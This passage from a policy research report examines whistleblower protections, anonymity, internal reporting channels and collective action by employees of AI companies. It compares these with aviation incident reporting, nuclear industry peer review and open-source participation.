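No version of this standard would cover every worry an AI researcher might have. The word "specific" seems to exclude a belief that the whole industry is moving too fast. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, told Transformer that even public-health language might not clearly cover emerging risks such as AI persuasion. Broader wording would protect more of these warnings, but companies would find it harder to tell a protected report from an ordinary dispute over strategy.

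### What a dismissed employee could recover

An employee who wins a case under the federal bill would be reinstated with the same seniority and receive twice the lost pay, plus compensation for legal costs. Double back pay may not be generous at companies that pay largely in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which median pay for Anthropic's engineers was about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If half is equity and a court excludes it from back pay, an engineer who lost a year's pay would receive twice the remaining $278,500. That is $557,000, the same as a year's ordinary pay, so the doubling would not penalize the company.

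Courts may include equity, but the law on unvested equity is unsettled. Gitau and colleagues propose naming equity explicitly in the bill. This would add only a few words and would address the kind of loss that Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the bill, an employee would need to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can prove otherwise. A presumption doesn't show who is telling the truth, but it puts the burden of producing evidence on the company, which holds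 most of it. It could also encourage employees who expect to be fired for another reason to file a report first.

For some of the people most exposed to retaliation, the timing of help probably matters more than the size of any eventual payment. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses their job may have to leave the United States within 60 days, and money awarded later would not prevent that. The bill does not mention immigration status, and it lets employees take a case to court only if the Labor Department has not decided it after 180 days. Gitau and colleagues propose giving work permits to people whose visas are at risk while their complaints are pending, and using temporary court orders to keep employees in their posts.

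### The limits of anonymity

Anonymity is meant to prevent retaliation rather than compensate for it. Large developers covered by SB 53 must provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the reporting employee each month how the investigation is going, according to Greenberg Traurig. To send these updates, the company needs a way to reply to someone whose name it doesn't know. This should also help investigators, who can use it to ask for missing details.

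Anonymity protects an employee only if many people could have written the report. If 200 people know about a skipped test, a manager who guesses at random has a 0.5 percent chance of naming the right one. If only eight know, the chance is 12.5 percent, and if the manager can narrow those eight to the two who objected in meetings, it is 50 percent. The most valuable information often comes from small teams, where anonymity is weakest. Most people also raise a concern openly with a supervisor before they try anything else, so they have already identified themselves before they file an anonymous report.

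There is little evidence that anonymous channels bring in additional reports. Kaplan and Schultz (2007), in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, found that having an anonymous channel made people less inclined to report through named ones. Some anonymous reports may therefore replace named reports, which are easier to investigate. Famous cases such as Beri and Baker's provide little evidence on this point, because people who stay anonymous rarely become famous.

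Anonymity can also weaken a later legal claim. An employee who is dismissed has to connect the dismissal to the report, and the company can answer that it did not know who made the report. The SEC's programme partly avoids this by letting people report anonymously through a lawyer, who keeps a record and can identify them when an award is due.

AIWI offers anonymity before the reporting stage, to employees who are still unsure whether a danger is serious. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders question independent experts without giving their names or revealing confidential information. Leaving out company secrets limits how well the expert can answer, but the answer could still prevent a mistaken report or give a hesitant employee the confidence to make a sound one.

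### What companies promise their own staff

OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its restrictive employment agreements. Late in 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic would soon be the second. In *AI labs' internal channels*, AIWI later reviewed the publicly disclosed channels at seven frontier companies and found wide differences in scope, protection from retaliation and the independence of reviews.

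OpenAI's policy lets employees raise almost any concern, but Transformer criticises it for containing few specific guarantees for the people who use it. An employee may not learn from it, for example, what would happen to their equity if a manager took offence. SB 53's mandatory channel covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of the Act, but it comes with a legal right to sue over retaliation.

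OpenAI offers an anonymous hotline, as SB 53 now requires of every large developer. Its reporting channels are weaker on independence than on anonymity, because they run through the legal team, which would also defend the company if a complaint became a lawsuit. The lawyers may investigate fairly, but the employee has no way of knowing. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to give officers and directors a quarterly summary of reports and responses, except when a report implicates them. Directors are still part of the company, but they are less likely than a product manager to have caused the problem.

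No company in Transformer's account had committed to publishing how often staff used its whistleblowing channel and what happened to their reports. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, calls such disclosure "Level 2 transparency"; Level 1 is publishing the policy itself. Alphabet and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. Koch said another company, which he did not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for disclosure. Such objections give employees some reason to doubt a company's channel.

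Without usage figures, the existence of a channel is very weak evidence that it works. If a company with 3,000 employees receives no reports in a year, its staff may have seen nothing wrong, may fear retaliation or may never have heard of the channel. A high number of reports is not necessarily a bad sign. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that American companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Well-run companies may attract more reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, but the result is still evidence against treating a lack of reports as success.

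The first official figures should come from California. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised totals of reports from covered employees every year from 1 January 2027. The law exempts the individual reports from public-records requests, which protects reporters but prevents outsiders from checking whether the state acted. Industry-wide totals would also not show whether staff at a particular company never report anything.

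### Telling an outside evaluator

Anthropic has promised METR access much like an employee's. Outside evaluators with such access can find dangers that would otherwise come to light only if an employee reported them. These evaluators usually have no equity in the company and do not depend on its managers for promotion, though their organisation depends on the company for continued access.

To an employee, an evaluator may seem safer to tell than a journalist and better informed than a regulator. The employee might only need to suggest which test records to examine, and the evaluator could then find the problem independently. But even that suggestion could be a forbidden disclosure. Under rules like those in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo and Anthropic's instructions to staff about METR, employees can generally discuss only what the company has approved, and only with people it has approved.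 After the OpenAI dismissals, few employees are likely to test these limits casually.

SB 53 protects reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, and the federal bill adds Congress, but neither covers reports to private evaluators. An employee with secret evidence of a catastrophic danger would have clearer protection in taking it to California's Attorney General than to METR, even if METR understood it better. Companies could change this by contract, allowing any employee to share safety information in confidence with a named evaluator and promising not to ask who had done so. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets, because the risk of exposing them is the companies' most reasonable objection.

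Staff at evaluation organizations also lack protection from the companies they assess. These staff may see that a company has left out bad results or designed a test to make a model look less capable. Gitau and colleagues point out that such a researcher is neither an employee nor a contractor of the AI company, so the federal bill would not cover them. The company could not dismiss the researcher, but it could ask for a replacement or end the evaluator's access. Losing access would also affect the researcher's coworkers, who may then press the researcher to stay quiet.

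Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The law for federal contractors sets a precedent by protecting contractors' employees who report wrongdoing, even though the government does not employ them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators alongside protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. These evaluators are well placed to notice a misleading summary, but the law's protection for employees does not cover them.

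## Do professional norms and colleagues make people more willing to act?

Laws and rewards change what an employee stands to lose by reporting a danger. The employee's profession and colleagues can also make a warning seem like part of the job, and colleagues can share the risk of giving it. But they can also discourage people from speaking if the normal thing to do is keep quiet.

### Codes with and without a licence

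In the United States, state boards license professional engineers, and a licensed engineer generally has to approve the plans for a bridge or a public building. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers puts public safety first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the code requires the engineer to notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. State boards enforce similar rules, and an engineer who breaks them can lose the right to practise.

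AI researchers have codes of ethics but do not need a licence to practise. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) requires ethical conduct of all its members. Under its code, they may need to blow the whistle if leaders do not act on a risk. But nobody has to join the ACM to train an AI model, and its harshest penalty is ending a membership.

Engineers could lose their licence for staying silent, which makes the licence a selective incentive in Olson's sense. The licence also makes objecting easier, because they can tell a manager "I could lose my licence" instead of "I think you're wrong". Where the law requires an engineer's approval, withholding it can stop the work, at least until the company finds another engineer. AI companies don't need a licensed researcher's approval to release a model.

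Licensing has gaps even in engineering. Many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so plenty of people who design cars and aircraft have no licence. A licensing board also needs an agreed standard to judge people by, and AI researchers still disagree about how much testing a dangerous model needs. A board for AI could probably punish a researcher who hid a failed test, but it would struggle to judge one who approved a training run that others thought reckless.

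### Does reading a code change decisions?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the effect of the code, which is not backed by a licence. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was central to the company's culture and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose one of two actions, or answered "unsure", for each of 11 situations.

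The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software kept a car's pollution within legal limits only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. In the situation about a responsibility to report, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 59 percent of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance, but it would matter if it were real. The comparison group had also read about ethical standards, which may have affected their answers. A code may also work slowly, through training and colleagues' expectations, which a single reading cannot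 reproduce. Only 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that the ACM had a code.

A news story seemed to have more influence. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may respond better to examples of the consequences of similar decisions. But they did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

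Ignorance of possible harm is probably not the main obstacle to acting. Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in 2024 for *A New Digital Divide?* (2025), and 78 percent agreed that technology can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as civil liberties. Yet 74 percent said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

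### A warning that did not stop the launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the US space shuttle. In July 1985 he warned his managers in writing that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints could fail and kill people. On 27 January 1986, the day before the shuttle Challenger was due to launch, he and his colleagues told NASA in a conference call that the seals might not work in the freezing weather forecast for the next morning.

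Thiokol at first advised against launching Challenger. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the company's advice over the engineers' objections. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

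The professional norm led people to give a clear warning, but they had no authority over what happened next. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so his superior signed it. Volkswagen's engineers also raised objections with their managers, as McNamara and colleagues note, but did not take their concerns to the authorities. The engineering society's code would have called for going to the authorities, though Boisjoly had only one night to do so.

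When Thiokol announced its new position, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. The engineers had already lost the argument and may have seen no point in repeating it. But the presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know the engineers still opposed it.

### What software engineers do with a concern

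Many software engineers describe a similar lack of power. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected 115 survey responses about ethical concerns with software and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They recruited people through social media, programming forums and a developer meetup, so the results cannot show how common such concerns are. Respondents had been coding for 17 years on average. Their most frequent concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

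How far a complaint got depended largely on how much of the business it called into question. When one engineer raised a problem with a simulation of construction cranes, the company investigated thoroughly and found a data-entry error. The same engineer also feared that rounding location coordinates would wrongly deny people flood insurance, and suggested marking doubtful cases for further checks. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in complaining, because the only remedy would have been to close the company. At an AI company, a concern about a skipped test is like the crane problem, but a belief that the company should stop building more capable models is closer to the payday lender's case.

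Refusing to do the work sometimes succeeded. An engineer on hospital software refused to endanger patients with a rushed update and told a manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. After one contractor resigned, he heard that the client had cancelled the project. Another turned down a contract on ethical grounds, but the company hired someone else.

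Colleagues could make speaking up harder as well as easier. Some respondents found it harder to raise a concern with a friendly boss, and one said working remotely had helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion. This fits the experiments in which thinking about loyalty reduced people's willingness to report a friend. But colleagues could also help an engineer who felt isolated. One used the staff directory to find people who shared their concerns, and started reading and discussion groups.

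One interviewee thought managers were more likely to give way to a group, because they could not risk losing many employees at once. But only two participants raised unions as a way to pursue ethical concerns, and one of them had tried to organise colleagues alone. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need the collective power to get problems fixed as well as the ability to recognise them. Their sample cannot establish this, since engineers whose managers quickly fixed the problem may have had less reason to respond, but Boisjoly's experience also suggests it.

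### Waiting for one more signature

Acting together reduces the risk to each person, but someone has to go first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will join them. A high threshold need not mean weak conviction, because an employee may care a great deal but be afraid of losing a visa.

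Suppose that ten employees are considering a public letter about a skipped safety test, and that each can see who has already signed:

| Employee | Signatures needed first | If everyone is there | If Dan is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | Signs | Signs |
| Ben | 1 | Signs | Signs |
| Cara | 2 | Signs | Signs |
| Dan | 3 | Signs | Absent |
| Six others | 4 | All sign | All wait |
| **Total signatures** | | **10** | **3** |

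Without Dan, the letter has seven fewer signatures, his own and those of the six people who needed to see a fourth name. Two companies with almost equally concerned employees can therefore produce letters with very different numbers of signatures. An outsider who sees only three names may conclude that hardly anyone is worried.

### Hidden preferences and matched complaints

The six people waiting may also hide what they think. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people express a view they don't hold because of social pressure. Since everyone hears only what others are willing to say, people in the majority can believe they are almost alone. Kuran used this idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised even many participants. Once a few people protested openly, others learned that many people shared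 their views.

Social pressure can also lead people to express support they do not feel. If nearly everyone in an office has signed a letter, an employee who disagrees may sign to avoid looking disloyal. In that case, a long list of signatures is no better evidence of employees' private opinions than a short one.

An information escrow can spare people from having to be the first to come forward. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described the idea in *Information Escrows* (2012). Someone gives a complaint to a trusted intermediary, who releases it only if an agreed condition is met, such as a matching complaint from another person. Callisto, an American non-profit, uses this approach for reports of sexual assault, connecting survivors with a counsellor when more than one names the same offender.

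In the example, each of the nine employees present could give an organiser a signature to publish only if at least four others also sign. The letter would then appear with nine names instead of three, even without Dan.

Escrows suit letters better than reports of an urgent danger. If only one engineer knows about a concealed failure, the escrow will never find a match, and the company may release the model while the complaint is held. An intermediary could also miss a match if two people describe the same skipped test differently. An escrow for employees of AI companies would therefore need a time limit, after which the intermediary asks whether the employee wants to report alone.

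### Three letters from AI employees

The largest show of unity came at OpenAI in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed a letter to the board in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had taken part in Altman's removal.

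Signing became safer as more employees signed, because OpenAI could hardly replace nearly all its staff. Microsoft had also offered them jobs. Not signing may have become riskier. According to Business Insider, long-serving employees had called colleagues late at night to urge them to sign. Many also had money at stake. They had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt.

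The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 offered its signatories no such safety. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that current and former employees asked for protection from retaliation and complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Only 13 people signed, and six of them withheld their names. Six of the other seven had already left the company whose conduct they knew about. The only current employee who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

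This roughly fits the threshold model, since former employees had less to lose by going first. But 13 signatures don't show that few people agreed, because the organisers may have approached only a small group.

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, drew far more support. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list that the programmer akrolsmir made that day contains 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) gives the same total and reports that staff at smaller companies, such as Thinking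 Machines, also signed.

The programmer Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 people had signed by 2 August, so about 86 percent of them had signed by the first evening. The organisers had probably collected most of the signatures before publication. If so, the launch worked much like an escrow, because hardly anyone had to be the first to appear in public.

Some signatories wanted to reveal opinions that employees had kept to themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought people in different companies and countries could coordinate once they saw that the others also wanted to slow down. Earlier in 2026, Google and OpenAI employees had used similar reasoning in a letter about military uses of AI, arguing that an attempt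 to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*).

| | OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | "Right to Warn", 2024 | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who signed** | More than 700 of about 770 employees | 13 current and former employees | 1,134 employees on the first day |
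| **By name** | Signatures by name, including senior executives | 7 named, 6 anonymous | 867 named, 267 anonymous |
| **Risk of signing** | Small once most colleagues had signed | Retaliation and lost job prospects | Probably small where leaders had signed |
| **Employer's response** | Executives supported it; the board was its target | OpenAI welcomed debate but did not adopt the demands | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
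| **What followed** | Altman returned and most of the board left | OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns four months later | Both companies supported work on the tools |

None of these results is clearly due to a letter alone. Investors and Microsoft also pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI published its policy after a complaint to the SEC and months of criticism of its employment agreements. In July 2026, the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed Altman. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he told a podcast "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

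The 2023 letter had the most support and the fastest result, but its signers wanted to restore a chief executive and remove the directors who oversaw him. Colleagues can therefore make people much more willing to act without making them more likely to act for safety.

### What does a signature reveal?

Many people signed "Pacing the Frontier" partly because its wording was mild. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, who called it "softpedaling". Soares complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. Thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was worth accepting to get so many important people to sign.

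Comments left by 70 signatories show how much people who signed the same statement disagreed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. All three supported preparing for a slowdown, but their signatures don't show what any of them would give up to bring one about.

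Signing still carried risk for some people. Almost a quarter of the signatories on the first day withheld their names, even though several of the industry's most powerful people had signed. Some may have feared their employer, while others may have wanted to avoid strangers' attention online. Jasmine Wang and Jacob Coxon signed by name. OpenAI later dismissed Wang, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But hundreds of their colleagues signed too, so there is little reason to think signing led to either departure.

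Loyalty to an employer could explain some of the differences between companies. Thezvi cites a count based on LinkedIn profiles in which 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind had signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also signed. But Anthropic may attract people who worry more about AI, and they would have been more likely to sign regardless of what he did. The percentages are rough, and across the three companies they come to about 4 percent, roughly half of Wang's later guess for the industry.

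Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that agreement between employees of such bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. Loyalty to one company is a weaker explanation when competitors' staff sign the same text, but it remains possible because senior people at several of those companies had signed too.

Financial interest is easier to see in 2023, when Altman's return protected the share sale. In 2026 it could have pushed people either way. A slowdown might reduce the value of AI companies, but rules that applied to everyone might also keep the leading companies from being overtaken. Comparing employees of the same company who owned different amounts of equity would help show how much money mattered. If new staff with almost no shares had signed the 2023 letter as readily as early employees with millions of dollars at stake, money would be a poor explanation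 for most of the signatures.

Civic commitment is more convincing when people act despite some personal risk and keep doing so. The named signatories of "Right to Warn" signed without any employer's endorsement, and at least two of the seven, Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, also signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later. By then Ziegler worked at Anthropic. Two people are far too few to represent more than a thousand, but signing both is better evidence of their conviction than signing either one alone.

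The organisers of a future letter could test some of these explanations. Before publishing it, they could invite employees to sign anonymously and tell a randomly chosen half that their chief executive had signed. If many more people in that half signed, fear of the employer would be an unlikely reason, since nobody's name would appear. Loyalty or trust in the chief executive's judgment would be more likely. The organisers could then ask the same people whether they would sign by name.

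## How have long-running voluntary safety schemes kept people taking part?

The AI open letters are too recent to show whether their signatories will stay involved, but aviation, nuclear power and open-source software have voluntary schemes that are decades old. Some have lasted by keeping the same people, and others by constantly replacing those who stop.

### Reporting a mistake in the air

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided crashing while approaching an airport near Washington. They told their company, but airlines had no system for sharing such warnings, according to NASA (2021). In December, TWA Flight 514 crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 92 people aboard.

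The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. But it could also fine pilots and suspend their licences, so it expected them to distrust a programme it ran itself, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. It therefore asked NASA, the space agency, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

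1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes an unsafe event or a hazard, online or on paper.
2. Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days. They group it with any other reports of the same event.
3. If the hazard needs attention, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
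4. The analysts choose some reports for closer study and may phone the reporter to clarify details.
5. NASA removes all identifying information. It returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and the date, and destroys the original report.
6. The anonymous record of a fully analysed report goes into a public database.

The returned strip is valuable because it proves that the pilot reported on time. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that they sent the report within 10 days and the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years. The violation must also have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA is not allowed to ask NASA who filed a report, and NASA is not allowed to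 disclose it to the FAA.

This immunity is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because only pilots who report get it. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude would normally have a reason to keep quiet, but under ASRS the safest choice is to report it to NASA that week.

Pilots learn about findings mainly through CALLBACK, a monthly newsletter that has printed extracts from reports since 1979 and had more than 33,200 email subscribers in 2023. NASA also issues alerts, which can lead to changes. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. But by the end of 2023 NASA had issued only 7,436 alerts from about 2.07 million reports, or one for every 278. Most reporters therefore never see their own report change anything, though they can read in CALLBACK what others have learned.

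### What the number of reports can show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month when it began. The table shows later totals. The 2011 figure comes from NASA (2013) and the others come from the briefing.

| Year | Reports | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 61,018 | 5,085 |
| 2014 | 90,100 | 7,508 |
| 2019 | 107,879 | 8,990 |
| 2020 | 65,656 | 5,471 |
| 2023 | 106,087 | 8,841 |

According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA interpreted the high number of reports in 2023 as a good sign. It may be, but the number also depends on how much people fly. Reports fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Online forms have also made reporting easier, and some reports now reach NASA through programmes at individual airlines. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes these programmes as agreements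 between the pilots' union, the airline and the FAA that give limited immunity to pilots who report mistakes to their own company.

Air traffic controllers provide somewhat better evidence that a scheme's design affects participation. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how controllers could already report to ASRS but sent far more reports after they got their own programme. ASRS officials also found the new reports more candid and detailed. But a new programme brings publicity as well as protection, so this comparison doesn't show how much the protection contributed.

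NASA deletes the names of people who report to ASRS, so nobody can calculate how many report more than once. Even if each pilot used it only once, ASRS could keep receiving plenty of reports as long as other pilots made mistakes and knew where to report them. Its long record is therefore evidence of a steady supply of reports, but perhaps not of lasting commitment by individuals.

People have also kept reporting to ASRS while it was short of staff. In an older InvestigateWest article, the ASRS director said that funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports was reaching record levels. About 10 part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20 percent of them. People may have tolerated this because their immunity did not depend on what NASA did with their reports.

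### Nuclear companies inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at all their plants. No law requires a company to join, but every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs.

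The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each plant about every two years. Teams of permanent staff and experienced people on loan from other plants watch operators at work and look for weaknesses. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5 and gives the company a confidential report. It has also presented the grades to the companies' chief executives when they meet, so the other executives see whose plants did poorly. Joseph Rees describes this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

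Companies have no legal duty to join INPO, but insurance leaves them little practical choice. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A company that left INPO would put its insurance at risk, and the remaining companies would no longer know whether they were helping to insure a badly run plant.

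Even this much pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, and the two top executives soon left. Peer pressure probably helped to remove them, but only after the regulator had ordered the shutdown, which INPO had no power to do.

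INPO's record is better evidence of why companies keep taking part than of why individuals do. Employers sponsor the engineers on its teams and may choose who goes. The engineers can learn how other plants solve problems that their own plants have, much as members of a standards committee learn from other firms. But INPO doesn't need any particular engineer to stay interested, because employers can send someone else next time.

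### What keeps programmers contributing?

Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, relies much more on individual choice. For *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, Lakhani and Wolf (2005) surveyed 684 developers in 287 projects. Intellectual stimulation and improving their skills were among the developers' most common motives, and reputation was among the least common.

In 2020, Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues asked 242 contributors many of the same questions for *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021). Learning and intellectual stimulation still ranked near the top. Of the ten motives in both surveys, reputation rose from last place to fifth, and enjoyment of working with the team rose from seventh to joint third. Needing the software for work fell from third to seventh. Contributors' motives may have changed, but Gerosa and colleagues recruited largely through social media, which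 may have attracted people who cared more about company and recognition.

Gerosa and colleagues also asked people, in their own words, why they had started and why they continued:

| Motive | Reason to start | Reason to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Needing the software | 29.0% | 21.7% |
| Learning | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Altruism | 18.0% | 26.7% |
| Belief in open-source ideals | 12.9% | 8.8% |
| Giving back for help received | 12.9% | 18.0% |
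| Pay | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Fun | 9.2% | 18.9% |
| Reputation | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| Attachment to the group | 3.2% | 8.8% |

Practical need was the most common reason to start, and altruism was the most common reason to continue. People gave more reasons for continuing (347) than for starting (281), which exaggerates the increases in the share of people giving a particular reason. For example, the share of people who cited learning rose slightly, but learning fell from 16 to 14 percent of all reasons given. Fun still rose by this measure, from 7 to 12 percent.

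Of the 65 people with at least 15 years' experience, five had started because of pay, but 16 gave it as a reason to continue. Being paid may have allowed them to stay, or companies may have hired people who had already shown they would stay.

These people were recalling the start of their work, which for some was decades earlier. The survey also reached only people who were still contributing. It missed anyone who joined for fun and left when they stopped enjoying the work, so it cannot show that fun makes people stay.

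It also cannot show how many leave. Pinto, Steinmacher and Gerosa looked at contribution records instead in *More Common Than You Think* (2016). In the popular projects they studied, about half of all contributors made only one contribution, and together these people accounted for less than 2 percent of the work. Some probably wanted to fix only one problem. A project can lose half its contributors in this way with little effect, if the small group who do most of the work stay.

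### Planning to stay and doing the work

*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combined results from 41 studies of open-source and similar projects. Altruism had a correlation of 0.53 with people's intention to continue but only 0.21 with the work they did. Monetary rewards had a correlation of 0.25 with both, although the figure for intentions came from only three samples.

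One plausible reason is that paid contributors have working hours set aside for the task, while volunteers have to find the time. Another is that people exaggerate motives that make them look good. The broader finding is that the gap between intention and effort is wider for intrinsic motives such as enjoyment and altruism, but it loses statistical significance without one unusually high result. It still gives standards bodies a reason to check who attends before relying on a survey in which members say they intend to stay.

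Omidmand and Nosratabadi found no sign that money reduces contributors' enjoyment of the work. Contributors who were paid or valued money tended to enjoy it slightly more. But companies may hire people who already enjoy the work, so researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they were hired to see whether pay changes their enjoyment.

The results for reputation are more useful to anyone designing a scheme. The wish for reputation had a correlation of 0.35 with effort on platforms that display points, ranks or similar markers, but no correlation on platforms without them. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's model, in which people earn no credit for acts that nobody sees, but only three samples came from platforms without such markers.

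### Who reports AI incidents?

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020 and was partly inspired by aviation, collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI systems. Unlike pilots who write to ASRS, most of its contributors did not witness what they report. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), most find a news article about an incident and submit it. Editors then decide whether it qualifies.

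By 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions. Of these, 934 were anonymous and 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each. The average hides how unevenly they share the work. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted who had submitted the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024:

| Submitter | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
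| Daniel Atherton | 149 | 23% |
| Anonymous submitters | 96 | 15% |
| Khoa Lam | 93 | 14% |
| Ingrid Dickinson | 49 | 7% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 29 | 4% |
| Everyone else | 241 | 37% |

Four named people supplied almost half of the incidents. Atherton, who supplied the most, also co-wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), an account of the editors' work. The list gives Dickinson's affiliation as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At least some of the most active contributors therefore had a professional connection to the subject and may not have been working in their spare time.

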